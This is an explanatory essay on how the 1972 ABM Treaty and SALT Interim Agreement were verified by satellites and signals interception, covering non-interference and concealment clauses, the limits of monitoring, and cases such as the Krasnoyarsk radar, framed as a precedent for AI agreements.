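# Non-interference with national technical means of verification: the 1972 arms treaties and AI agreements

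## The 1972 treaties and the problem of checking them

US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two nuclear arms agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers from which each side could fire such missiles. The two sides had negotiated the agreements for two and a half years, in the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In its letter submitting the texts to Nixon, the State Department (1972) called them the first bilateral agreements between nuclear powers to limit strategic nuclear arms.

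Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each government would watch the other from outside with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it. Governments that wanted to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would also need to check on one another, and if they would not admit inspectors, the 1972 arrangement is an obvious precedent to examine.

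Monitoring means collecting information on what another party is doing. Verification means using that information, and any other evidence, to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. Photographing a half-built missile silo from a satellite is monitoring, while deciding whether the silo breaks a treaty is verification. Two people can look at the same photograph and disagree about whether it shows a violation.

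The agreements call the monitoring equipment "national technical means of verification", usually shortened to national technical means (NTM). Neither text defines the phrase, but it covers a state's own equipment for observing another state from outside its territory. *Arms control and satellites*, a Space Review history that draws on declassified documents, describes the phrase as a euphemism. It stood mainly for reconnaissance satellites, which both countries had operated for about a decade and neither discussed in public.

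National technical means also included radio receivers. Engineers who test a missile need to know how its parts performed, so they fit it with instruments that send measurements, called telemetry, to the ground by radio during the flight. Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, noted in *The Role of Technology in Covert Intelligence Collection* (1974) that receivers far outside the testing country can often pick up these signals. Outsiders find the signals harder to interpret than the engineers do, but they still learn a good deal about the test.

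### What the agreements limited

An ABM system in 1972 consisted of interceptor missiles, the launchers that fired them and the radars that guided them. The treaty restricted these defences on the reasoning that a country facing an effective one would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Its preamble presents the limits as a way to curb the race in offensive arms.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) prohibits a defence of the whole national territory. It allows each party one deployment area around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, each with a radius of 150 kilometres. Each area may hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and the treaty also limits radars. It bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. A protocol of July 1974 reduced each party to one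 deployment area.

Under these rules, the Soviet Union could keep the system it had already built around Moscow, and the United States could continue with its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota. But the United States had to abandon a second site, near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where construction had begun, as the State Department explained. The full American programme would have had 12 such complexes, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department history of the talks.

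The other agreement, the *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, restricted offensive missiles by limiting their launchers, which are the silos, submarine tubes or vehicles from which missiles are fired. Neither party could start building additional fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. A protocol set numerical ceilings for missiles on submarines. A party could increase from its existing level to its ceiling only by retiring an equal number of older launchers.

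| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed land-based ICBM launchers in May 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 (estimate) |
| Submarine launchers before replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The figure of 1,618 is not in the agreement. It is an American estimate that includes launchers still under construction. The parties agreed to stop building, and each relied on its own count to know at what number the other had stopped. If the American count had been badly wrong, the United States would have had no agreed Soviet number to correct it against.

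The agreement also left the Soviet Union well ahead in launchers. According to Atomic Archive, Soviet ICBMs had risen from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, while the United States had not increased its missile deployments since 1967. The United States led in long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. It was also fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. The freeze limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the number of launchers was arguably not what mattered most militarily.

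### Why there were no inspectors

Robert Perry, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that an agreement needs no checking if the parties trust each other enough, or if violations would be either obvious or too minor to matter. The SALT agreements met neither condition. The two governments did not trust each other, and the American government believed that a violation could be vitally important.

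The usual way to check compliance would have been on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors enter the inspected party's territory or facilities. American negotiators asked for it in some form from 1946 to 1970. According to Perry, Soviet negotiators usually replied that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

Moscow had reasons to refuse inspectors even if it did not mean to cheat. Perry quotes John Newhouse, who wrote a history of the talks, on the advantage that a closed society has over an open one. The United States concealed rather little, so Soviet inspectors would have learned little there that they could not find out anyway, while American inspectors would have learned a lot in the Soviet Union. Even an equal exchange of inspectors would therefore have put the Soviet side at a disadvantage.

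The dispute had already narrowed one agreement, the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded in July 1963 against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Western delegates wanted inspectors who could establish whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not accept them. Realtime1960s' *agreement reached on nuclear test ban* recounts that the treaty therefore left out underground tests. It banned only tests that the parties could check from a distance, without inspectors.

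### Open Skies and the U-2

Aerial reconnaissance was a possible alternative to inspectors on the ground. At a summit in Geneva in 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower made a proposal that became known as Open Skies. As Muszyński-Sulima (2023) describes it in *Cold War in Space*, the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military installations, allow reconnaissance flights over their territory, and provide the facilities that each other's flights needed.

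The United States had good reason to want such a deal. Its newest maps of some Soviet regions dated from the time of the tsars, and the Soviet security service had caught most of the agents it sent in. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the proposal. Muszyński-Sulima's explanation, much like Newhouse's, is that Soviet intelligence already had good access to American secrets and would have gained less from the flights. Scoville recalled that the Russians disparaged the plan as legalised espionage.

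The United States flew over the Soviet Union anyway, using the U-2, a spy plane it had designed for illegal overflights at altitudes Soviet fighters could not reach. The photographs were valuable, showing, for example, that the Soviet fleet of long-range bombers was far smaller than the US Air Force had claimed. But the government could not easily publish this evidence, because doing so would have meant admitting that it had violated Soviet airspace. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet surface-to-air missile brought down a U-2, and Soviet forces captured the pilot. Eisenhower approved no more flights over the Soviet Union after that.

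The replacement arrived within months, in August 1960, when an American CORONA satellite returned its first film of Soviet territory in a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air. Muszyński-Sulima reports that earlier that year the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs by 1961. A month after the flight, the CIA had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25.

### How Moscow came to tolerate satellites

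At first, it was unclear whether such satellites were legal. A state controls the airspace above its territory, and on one old theory this control extends upward without limit. The Soviet Union undermined that theory in 1957, when it flew Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, over the United States and many other countries without asking permission. According to a legal discussion in the released files of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that ran the American satellites, Soviet lawyers then needed a theory under which a Sputnik could lawfully fly over other countries while "space espionage" remained unlawful.

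Soviet statements about satellites from these years conflict. War on the Rocks quotes an exchange in Paris in May 1960, shortly after the loss of the U-2, in which the French president Charles de Gaulle told Khrushchev that Russian satellites crossed France every day without his permission. Khrushchev answered that he cared only about manned craft. Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes. Yet in the same year a Soviet jurist declared in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* that collecting intelligence by satellite was unlawful, and his government soon took the same position at the United Nations. *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, a Reuters report of September 1962 available on Papers Past, lists a Soviet demand to ban space vehicles with "espionage" equipment for photographing the ground.

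In 1962 the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, resolved to defend the principle of reconnaissance from space whenever Moscow pressed for a ban, according to the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council*. A supporting paper, the National Security Council's *NSC Action 2454* (1962), argued that nobody had objected when astronauts or the Tiros weather satellites took photographs from orbit, and that a reconnaissance satellite differed from these only in how well it performed. The drafters judged their own side's case the sounder one "from a technical legal standpoint".

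The Soviet position softened during 1963. In July, Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that satellite observation could replace on-site inspection for checking a nuclear test ban. In December, the UN General Assembly unanimously passed Resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for outer space. According to a paper in the NRO's files, the Soviet Union and its allies gave up language that would have outlawed espionage by satellite to reach this compromise.

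The CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance*, an American interagency memorandum of January 1964, suggests two reasons for the change. The first is that the Soviet Union was launching its own camera satellites by 1963, so it had less reason to want them banned. Khrushchev had hinted at these satellites to Spaak and even offered to show him some of the pictures. The second, simpler reason is that Moscow had no feasible way to stop the American satellites. The memorandum describes its evidence as inconclusive, and historians still cannot say how much each reason mattered because most of the Russian archives remain closed.

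No one signed anything about satellites at this stage. Gerald Steinberg, a political scientist, wrote a book on the subject, *Satellite Reconnaissance: The Role of Informal Bargaining* (1983). In an article, *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations*, he argues that formal, highly visible talks tend to impede the flexibility needed for compromise, even when political and technical conditions would otherwise allow one. The satellite case fits this argument well, because a formal negotiation would have forced both governments to state positions they preferred to leave unstated. Washington would not admit that its satellites existed, and Moscow could hardly endorse in public what it had called espionage. Instead, the United States kept flying its satellites, the Soviet Union complained less and began flying its own, and a UN resolution passed without the disputed sentence.

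The weakness of such an understanding was that the Soviets could have renewed their demand for a ban at any time. In the words of the CIA memorandum, they had "relaxed (but not abandoned)" the demand, and they had done so without prejudice to later negotiations.

Meanwhile, the satellites were changing American views on inspection. According to a study attached to the same memorandum, the United States now had, in effect, the coverage that Eisenhower had asked for in 1955, although it still needed sources of information besides the photographs. By 1965, Perry writes, some American arms control officials had concluded that they could verify limits on missile launchers without entering the Soviet Union. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly suggested the same in October 1967, and by mid-1968 the government was privately willing to accept verification without inspectors. Officially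 it kept asking for them until 1970, when the Soviet side refused to consider inspection any further.

### The three paragraphs and the Commission

The 1972 agreements turned the silent understanding into an obligation. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement have the same three paragraphs, apart from the name of the agreement:

1. Each party shall use the national technical means at its disposal to provide assurance of compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law.
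2. Neither party may interfere with the other's national technical means while they operate in that manner.
3. Neither party may use deliberate concealment measures that impede verification by national technical means, though this requires no change in current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

Satellites can give a party reason to suspect a violation without showing whether one occurred, so the parties also needed a forum for complaints. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US–Soviet body that the parties also used for the Interim Agreement. The State Department expected that one party would raise a question based on what its national technical means had shown, and that the other could supply information to clear the matter up. The Commission could also consider cases of unintended interference with monitoring equipment.

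Under Article XIII, the parties could use the Commission to "consider" questions of compliance and provide information "on a voluntary basis", but the Commission had no authority to investigate, rule that a violation had occurred or impose a penalty. A government that remained dissatisfied could protest, adjust its own forces within the limits, or withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

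## What each side could see from outside, and how the limits were written to match

A government could complain to the Commission only about something its own equipment had detected. American officials therefore wanted limits on things their equipment detected well, and the 1972 texts mostly follow that preference. When the texts leave out a weapon, one reason is usually that it was hard to detect, though this is seldom the only reason.

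### Photographs from orbit

A camera satellite's resolution is the width of the smallest object an analyst can distinguish in its photographs, and its swath is the width of the strip of ground it photographs as it passes. Fine resolution is hard to get over a wide swath, so during the 1960s the United States flew different satellites for searching and for close inspection.

CORONA satellites searched for sites, and the early versions could show objects about eight metres across under ideal conditions (Perry, 1977). Perry's *Breakout Warning* was a top-secret RAND study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that became public only in 2025. Photographs of roughly that quality were enough to establish how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had and where they were. GAMBIT, which the NRO first launched in 1963, took much sharper pictures of places that CORONA had found. By 1970, according to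 Perry, analysts could routinely distinguish objects of about 45 centimetres. Such detail let them estimate a missile's range or a bomber's load, as The Space Review explains.

HEXAGON, which the NRO first launched in June 1971, did much of the work of both CORONA and GAMBIT. It photographed a swath of 300 miles at a resolution of about 75 centimetres, whereas a GAMBIT frame covered about five miles. HEXAGON replaced CORONA, whose programme ended in 1972, but GAMBIT stayed in service because its photographs had improved greatly during HEXAGON's development.

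The Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped plan for the arms talks, then wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American negotiating proposals assumed wide-area photographs that only HEXAGON, still two years from its first launch, would provide. Nixon reversed the decision and cancelled a different reconnaissance project, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory.

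These satellites returned their film in capsules, about one a week for HEXAGON, so analysts saw events days or weeks late. KENNEN, the first American satellite to send pictures down almost immediately, became operational only in 1977. Clouds hid an average of 60 percent of the Soviet Union, and the cameras needed the sun well above the horizon. There was also not always a satellite in orbit. Perry expected GAMBIT to provide about 120 days of coverage in 1977 and HEXAGON about 180. By then, the periods with neither in orbit were short and totaled only 60 to 90 days a year.

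### Radar signals and telemetry

A photograph shows what a weapon looks like but reveals less about how well it works, so the United States also intercepted Soviet signals. It had ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union, and it sent ships and aircraft to the areas where test missiles came down. By 1972 it also had new satellites for intercepting signals. RHYOLITE, first in orbit in June 1970, intercepted telemetry. JUMPSEAT followed in March 1971, mainly to monitor Soviet air-defence radars, while a series of small, cheap satellites called Program 989 measured the characteristics of ABM radars.

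In November 1970, Electromagnetic Systems Laboratories, a contractor that built listening equipment for the NRO, described how photographs and intercepted signals would work together. If the Soviet Union built more ABM sites, photographs would reveal the construction first. If it improved the sites it already had, the earliest sign might be a new radar signal, or an old radar operating in a new way. Telemetry from the test ranges would provide further evidence.

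Listening works only if the other side transmits something. Engineers can turn a radar off or encrypt telemetry, as Soviet engineers later did. When a source goes quiet, the listener can't tell from the silence why it stopped transmitting. Perry thought much of the evidence from signals was of doubtful worth without photographs to confirm it.

### What the Soviet Union could see

Much less information is public about Soviet equipment, and most of it comes from American estimates. Perry estimated that Soviet satellites around 1970 had a resolution of 1.75 to 2 metres and were at least five to seven years behind American ones. By the mid-1970s, American analysts thought the best Soviet photographs showed details as small as about 90 centimetres.

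The gap mattered less than these figures suggest. A photograph with two-metre resolution is good enough to find a missile field or a large radar under construction, and the Soviet Union had other ways to learn about American forces. Harris, in *Breakout*, a 1976 draft of a companion RAND study, points to the American press and intercepted American communications, from which Moscow learned a lot about American programmes and about which Soviet secrets had leaked.

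Perry suspected that Soviet officials did not realise how sharp American photographs were when they signed the agreements. His main evidence is that their negotiators treated the U-2 as a spying tool but accepted satellites, although by 1970 GAMBIT satellites were producing pictures nearly as good as the U-2's had been in 1960. This evidence is weak, because the Soviets may have objected to the U-2 only because it flew through their airspace, which satellites did not. He had better grounds for saying that they understood by 1976, since Soviet units were by then hiding equipment from particular American satellites.

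### Why the agreements counted launchers

By 1968 officials in Washington assumed that photographs could verify the numbers of ballistic missiles, bombers and submarines. They expected trouble telling long-range missiles from shorter-range ones, and they doubted that anyone could reliably identify or count mobile launchers.

Missile silos are easy to monitor from photographs. Building one means digging a deep hole at a remote site, pouring concrete, and adding roads and fences. The work takes many months, and the finished silo stays where it is. In 1968 American intelligence analysts stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes during the previous year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, they were willing to say this because they were confident that CORONA would have photographed any new complex. Missile submarines were also easy to monitor,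 since they took a long time to build and came from a small number of known shipyards.

Launcher numbers were only a rough guide to military strength. The drafters often had to limit something visible as a substitute for what they cared about, and sometimes they found no substitute.

| What mattered militarily | What the 1972 texts limited | What the other side could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles ready to fire | Fixed launchers and submarine tubes | Construction of silos and submarines |
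| Weight that a missile can carry | Growth in the dimensions of silos | The size of the silo |
| Warheads on each missile | Nothing | Flight tests, which were hard to interpret |
| Mobile long-range missiles | Nothing | A launcher, while it was in the open |
| Missiles in storage | Nothing | Very little once they were under a roof |
| A missile defence of the whole country | ABM sites, and the size and location of large radars | Construction that lasted years |
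| Air-defence missiles that could stop ballistic missiles | Upgrades, and tests "in an ABM mode" | Tests, mainly through radar signals |

The rule on silo dimensions was a substitute for a limit on throw weight, the weight that a missile can carry towards its target. American officials preparing for the talks wanted to control throw weight, but Captain John Meceda, who reported on their meetings for the NRO, noted that nobody had indicated how to verify such a limit. The parties to the Interim Agreement settled for an understanding that a party modernising its silos would not increase their dimensions by more than 10–15 percent. Analysts can measure silos, and a bigger missile generally needs a bigger silo.

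It was a loose substitute, because making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would increase its volume by 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). A party could also fit a more powerful missile into a silo of the same size by using the space better.

### What escaped the freeze

The American government refused to include MIRVs, the multiple warheads described earlier, arguing that national technical means could not verify a limit on them. It was right in that a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone.

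A ban on testing MIRVs looked more promising, because a MIRV test releases several objects in space, and radars can track them. But American reconnaissance satellites also released film capsules. By 1969 GAMBIT and CORONA each carried two, and HEXAGON would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO examined whether a treaty could distinguish capsules from warheads by their weight, drag, propulsion, or the time and place of their release. In October 1969 he reported that none of these was distinctive enough for a precise, verifiable ban. A ban broad enough to cover MIRV tests might also have prohibited the satellites meant to verify it.

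The refusal was also political, since the United States had little wish to give up its own MIRVs. Meceda also raised an objection that better satellites would not have resolved, arguing that a test ban would bind only the United States because Congress would never fund secret tests and the Soviet leadership faced no such obstacle.

The American delegation proposed banning mobile land-based ICBMs, but the Soviet side would not agree. Shortly before the signing, the United States withdrew the proposal and issued a unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union, that it would consider the deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the aims of the Interim Agreement.

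The agreement limited only launchers, so a party could build as many missiles as it liked and keep the extras in warehouses. Checking the warehouses or factories would have required inspectors.

Bombers were an exception, because the agreement did not limit them even though American officials expected to be able to count them from photographs. Leaving them out preserved the American lead. A limit depended on whether the parties wanted one, as well as on whether they could count the weapons.

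### Air-defence missiles in an ABM role

The limits on ABM sites were easy to check, because HEXAGON would have photographed any new site the Soviet Union started. The limits on large radars were also easy to check, and according to Perry they were the main safeguard against a less visible danger. The Soviet Union could have improved its many surface-to-air missiles (SAMs), meant for shooting down aircraft, until they could also shoot down ballistic missiles. It would then have had a nationwide defence without building any new ABM launchers.

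American suspicion centred on the SA-5 missile. Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who worked on the question, later wrote that intelligence analysts had always regarded it as an anti-aircraft weapon. The people who feared it could be upgraded into an ABM system were mostly weapons engineers outside the intelligence agencies. In June 1970, during the talks, a Soviet official confirmed the CIA's view that such an upgrade would require replacing virtually all the SA-5's components. Stevens thought this largely settled the matter.

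But the treaty still needed a rule, and a missile's potential is not something that a camera can record. The drafters prohibited upgrades and also prohibited tests of air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode". In a unilateral statement, the United States listed the events it would count as such a test:

- a SAM launcher fires an ABM interceptor;
- a SAM interceptor takes part in a test with an ABM missile, an ABM radar or a re-entry vehicle, or flies higher than any aircraft would;
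- a SAM radar takes part in a test with an ABM missile, an ABM radar or a re-entry vehicle.

Allen, by August 1972 a major general responsible for several of the NRO's satellite programmes, pointed out that publishing the list had committed the government, and therefore his organisation, to detecting such tests. He expected that to be difficult. Soviet air-defence missiles often flew without telemetry in routine tests, so the United States could not protest just because telemetry was missing. Photographs would help little unless analysts could recognise the buildings where the Soviet Union kept nuclear warheads. Soviet operators had also already limited the emissions of one air-defence radar.

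Stevens and Allen could both be right. Stevens thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to gain much from an upgrade, and Allen doubted that the United States would notice a well-hidden one. An American president could reasonably accept the treaty based on Stevens's judgement, but he would then be relying on an assessment of Soviet engineering as well as on satellites.

### Warnings from the satellite operators

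The people who ran the satellites were less confident than the people drafting the treaty. On 14 December 1970 an Air Force major on the NRO's staff complained, in NRO's *Verification Papers* (1970), about studies the CIA was preparing for the National Security Council. He and his colleagues had already made the studies on fixed and mobile ICBMs somewhat more pessimistic. He had now read another, which praised every American system, and he feared it would lead the Council to place "blind" faith in them. He complained that the studies left out the effects of the season and bad weather, and he wanted someone to explain the satellites' limits to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

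Other NRO officers wrote similar notes in early 1971. One complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could verify. The NRO had a reason to lower expectations in advance, because it expected to be blamed for any violation it missed. But the warnings name specific problems, which Perry's later figures on cloud and coverage confirm.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had raised different objections in the spring of 1968. They argued that treaty work would take satellites away from watching for threats, and that nobody could test the assumption that violations would be discovered in time to respond. They also worried that if satellite photographs were the only proof of a violation, the United States could not make an accusation without revealing what its satellites could do. In May 1969, NASA suggested getting around this with an open satellite system built only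 for checking treaties. The government did not take up the idea.

In October 1969 the NRO estimated what monitoring would cost. It was planning four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year and thought an agreement could, at worst, require six of each. On average over five years, the additional HEXAGONs would cost $96 million and the additional GAMBITs $48 million. More Program 989 satellites would add between $8 million and $28 million. The largest item, the HEXAGONs, came from a requirement to photograph built-up areas twice every six months in search of mobile ABM launchers, not from the need to monitor fixed silos.

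The extra launches never happened. The Space Review lists three HEXAGON launches a year in 1972 and 1973, two a year in 1974 and 1975, and one a year after that. GAMBIT launches fell from four in 1972 to two by 1975. This suggests the NRO found its existing satellites good enough to monitor the 1972 limits, although the number of launches understates the coverage because newer satellites stayed in orbit longer.

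### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why a silo is so much easier to monitor than a mobile launcher. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a silo takes 18 months to build, that a camera satellite passes over it nine times in that period, and that cloud blocks the view on half the passes. The silo escapes notice only if all nine passes are cloudy:

0.5⁹ = 1/512, or about 0.2 percent

If cloud blocks 60 percent of passes, the average Perry gives for the Soviet Union, the chance of missing the silo rises to only about 1 percent.

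Now suppose that the satellite is looking for a mobile launcher, which spends 5 percent of its time in the open and the rest in a shed. On any one pass, the launcher must be outside and the sky must be clear, so the chance of photographing it is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. The chance of photographing it at least once in nine passes is:

1 − 0.975⁹ = about 20 percent

The satellite would need about 246 passes to be as likely to detect this launcher as it is to detect the silo. At one pass every two months, that would take 41 years.

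Counting mobile launchers is harder still. If the other side has 100, about five will be in the open on a clear day. Over 18 months, the satellite will almost certainly photograph some of them, which proves that mobile launchers exist. But the analyst cannot tell whether the five in one photograph are the same as the five in the next, and so cannot say whether the total is 50 or 200. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because one clear photograph is enough to show a violation. The ABM Treaty bans mobile ABM systems completely.

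These calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the passes are independent. In practice they are not. Some regions are cloudy for whole seasons, so cloud on one pass makes cloud on the next more likely, and a satellite's orbit is predictable, so the launcher's crew can know when it is coming. Perry reports that from 1975 Soviet trackers could tell GAMBIT from HEXAGON, and that Soviet units left some equipment uncovered when HEXAGON passed, then covered or removed it before the arrival of GAMBIT, which took sharper pictures. The NRO once flew GAMBIT in an orbit normally used for HEXAGON, and it photographed things that the Soviet side had previously hidden.

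If a mobile launcher's crew drives it indoors before every satellite pass, the 20 percent falls to almost nothing. Builders cannot move a half-built silo, but they can cover it, which is one reason the treaties also needed a rule on concealment.

### How much detection is enough

No monitoring system finds everything, so a government has to decide how much it needs to find. American officials used the standard of "adequate verification", which means that a state can detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. *SALT II*, a paper on verification from the debate over the successor treaty, defines verification as adequate if the United States would discover a covert attempt to deploy a strategically significant number of weapons in time to protect itself. The definition does not require detecting every small violation.

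The standard works well for silos. Ten illegal silos would have added less than 1 percent to the 1,618 Soviet launchers that the United States counted in 1972. Gaining a real advantage would have required hundreds, and each additional site would have given satellites another chance to detect the cheating.

However, the standard depends on judging how many extra weapons are significant and how long a response would take, which photographs cannot show. The Joint Chiefs raised this point in their 1968 objection about timing. A state that needs three years to respond must detect a violation much earlier than one that needs six months, even if both have the same satellites.

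Perry applied the standard to what he called "breakout", in which the Soviet Union would prepare new weapons secretly and then deploy them quickly. This was the case that worried American officials most. He wrote that the United States was assuming that its equipment could provide conclusive evidence, and that nobody could hide a build-up well enough or long enough to threaten the strategic balance. It was also assuming that the Soviet Union would not try as long as it believed both of these things. Deterrence therefore depended both on what American satellites could do and on what Soviet leaders thought they could do.

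A new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, which normally gave plenty of warning. Perry worried about weapons that a state could develop and stockpile out of sight and then deploy in nine months or less. His example was the SS-20, a Soviet missile with too short a range to count under the Interim Agreement. Adding a third stage would make it an ICBM, and Soviet engineers could test the parts separately. Cruise missiles were also difficult, because a larger fuel section could double the range of one that analysts had classified as short-range.

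He found American equipment adequate for the agreements that existed before 1977, provided nobody interfered with the satellites and concealment did not increase, but he was not confident about either condition. He concluded that no available national technical means could guarantee early enough warning of breakout. He recommended considering reserve satellites that the United States could launch at short notice, and thought negotiators might have to bring back on-site inspection. Perry argued in his unclassified paper of the same year that limits on new kinds of weapons might require the Soviet Union to expose more of its hardware and research institutions.

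His study is best read as an account of what could go wrong. He acknowledged that a breakout attempt might seem unlikely, and the study did not go through RAND's usual review because his material was secret. But his argument about hidden preparation does not depend on his view of Soviet intentions, because a camera cannot photograph what happens inside an ordinary factory.

Harris concluded that the treaties' concealment rules covered "only a small portion" of the characteristics that mattered in the strategic competition, because the bans on interference and concealment protect only the checking of compliance with the treaty. If a treaty does not limit warhead accuracy, for example, hiding improvements in accuracy does not impede verification. Harris gave no percentage, and one would be hard to calculate. He listed advances in missile-defence technology, the ability to find submarines, and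 the accuracy and manoeuvrability of warheads among the things left out.

Harris also thought the problem would get worse. As concealment improved, negotiators would be tempted to limit whatever they could still verify, even when other things mattered more, and the share of activities protected from concealment would shrink. He therefore recommended that future treaties include some limits that were hard to verify, because once a treaty limits an activity, the parties may no longer deliberately hide it from each other's monitoring. He wanted to do this only where the United States had a fair chance of noticing the concealment, since otherwise the limit would bind only the party that obeyed it.

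### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The most awkward case for confidence in satellites was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was one of the largest objects that the ABM Treaty restricted, yet American intelligence identified it only in 1983, several years after construction began. The treaty allowed a party to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence, and analysts can check a radar's position and direction from photographs more easily than its purpose. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

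The arithmetic in the silo example counts every clear pass as a detection, so it implies that a building that size would almost certainly have been noticed sooner. In practice, someone has to point the camera at the right region and then recognise what is in the picture. Perry had already described a case where recognition failed. American satellites photographed underground grain stores in the Soviet Union for several years, but nobody identified them until émigrés explained where and what they were. Something similar may have happened at Krasnoyarsk, in a region where nobody expected such a radar.

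The system still met the standard of adequate verification. Large radars take so long to build that the United States found this one before it was finished, and it never went into operation. The same delay in detection would have mattered far more with a weapon that took only 18 months to build.

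## The right to watch: how the first paragraph was negotiated and what it permits

By May 1972 American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for almost twelve years without its written consent. Paragraph 1 of Article XII, a single sentence that mentions neither satellites nor photographs, came close to giving that consent. The two delegations never discussed in detail what equipment the sentence covered.

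### What the words say

Under the first paragraph, each party "shall use" the national technical means "at its disposal" for the purpose of "providing assurance of compliance" with the treaty. It must do so "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".

The words "shall use" make monitoring a duty, though neither government needed to be told to watch the other. The duty requires very little. A party has to use only the means it has, and the article does not specify how many satellites it must own or how often it must look. The wording matters more for the party being watched, because a government that has agreed that its rival *shall* monitor it can hardly complain later that monitoring is in itself a hostile act.

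The phrase "at its disposal" is broader than "its own" would have been, because it can include a receiver that belongs to an ally or stands on an ally's land.

The condition about international law limits what the rest of the sentence permits. It refers to law outside the treaty without declaring any method lawful, and in 1972 no treaty or court had settled whether a state could spy from orbit. Read strictly, the sentence permits satellites only if the law already permitted them.

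But if the strict reading made satellites unlawful, the article would have required the parties to verify compliance while leaving them almost no lawful way to do so. American officials preparing for the talks had concluded in May 1969 that satellites were the only feasible means of monitoring an agreement, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, a set of notes for a later meeting. Lawyers generally avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless, and this one would also have made most of the treaty impossible to verify.

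### Which methods it covered

| Method | Covered by paragraph 1? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Yes | No state has sovereignty in outer space, and both parties used them |
| Ships and aircraft on or above the high seas | Yes | The high seas are open to all states |
| Radars and receivers on a party's own territory | Yes | They intrude on nobody |
| Radars and receivers in third countries | Probably | The host agrees, but the delegations never discussed them |
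| Spying by people | Probably not | It is not "technical" |
| Aircraft in the other party's airspace | No | Each state controls its own airspace |

The legal case for satellites rested largely on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union had both joined. The treaty does not mention reconnaissance, but it leaves space free for all states to use and bars them from claiming any part of it. A camera in orbit above Siberia is therefore not in Soviet territory.

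Aircraft flights over foreign territory are the method most clearly excluded from the permitted national means, although even here the record is thin. Perry reports that in 1970 the Soviet delegation made clear that it distinguished those means from espionage, but never put the distinction into treaty language. It commented only informally that the U-2 flights had been espionage, and Perry thought it could someday say the same of a satellite with a sharp enough camera. The treaty text gives little support to such a claim. Control of airspace is a generally recognised principle, and no comparable principle limits the sharpness of photographs. Still, the American delegation did not press for an explanation and may not have wanted one.

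The status of ground stations in third countries, such as those from which the United States listened to Soviet missile tests, was more doubtful. The legal argument for these stations is good, because a government can allow a receiver on its own land, and a receiver that picks up signals after they have crossed a border does not enter anyone else's territory. The doubt came from the word "national" and from the silence at the talks. The State Department's letter to Nixon of June 1972 gives the stations a little support. In it, the department explained that the treaty stops the parties from putting new early-warning radars in third countries, but does not restrict radars for verification in this way. This was only the American reading, but the comment would make little sense if verification equipment had to stay on a party's own territory.

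The word "technical" came from the Soviet side, and Perry remarked that it could mean "so little or so much". Most obviously, it excludes human agents. A government may still use what defectors or émigrés tell it when it judges compliance, as American analysts did with the underground grain stores, but it cannot claim that the other party has agreed to tolerate its informants. A device that an agent hides near a test range is a harder case. It is technical, but planting it means operating secretly inside the other state, so it probably fails the condition about international law.

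The parties also exempted some monitoring equipment from the treaty's own limits. They had restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and could help guide ABM interceptors. A radar's "potential", its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, could not exceed three million. Larger radars were allowed in the permitted ABM areas, at test ranges, for early warning along the border, for tracking objects in space and for use as national technical means.

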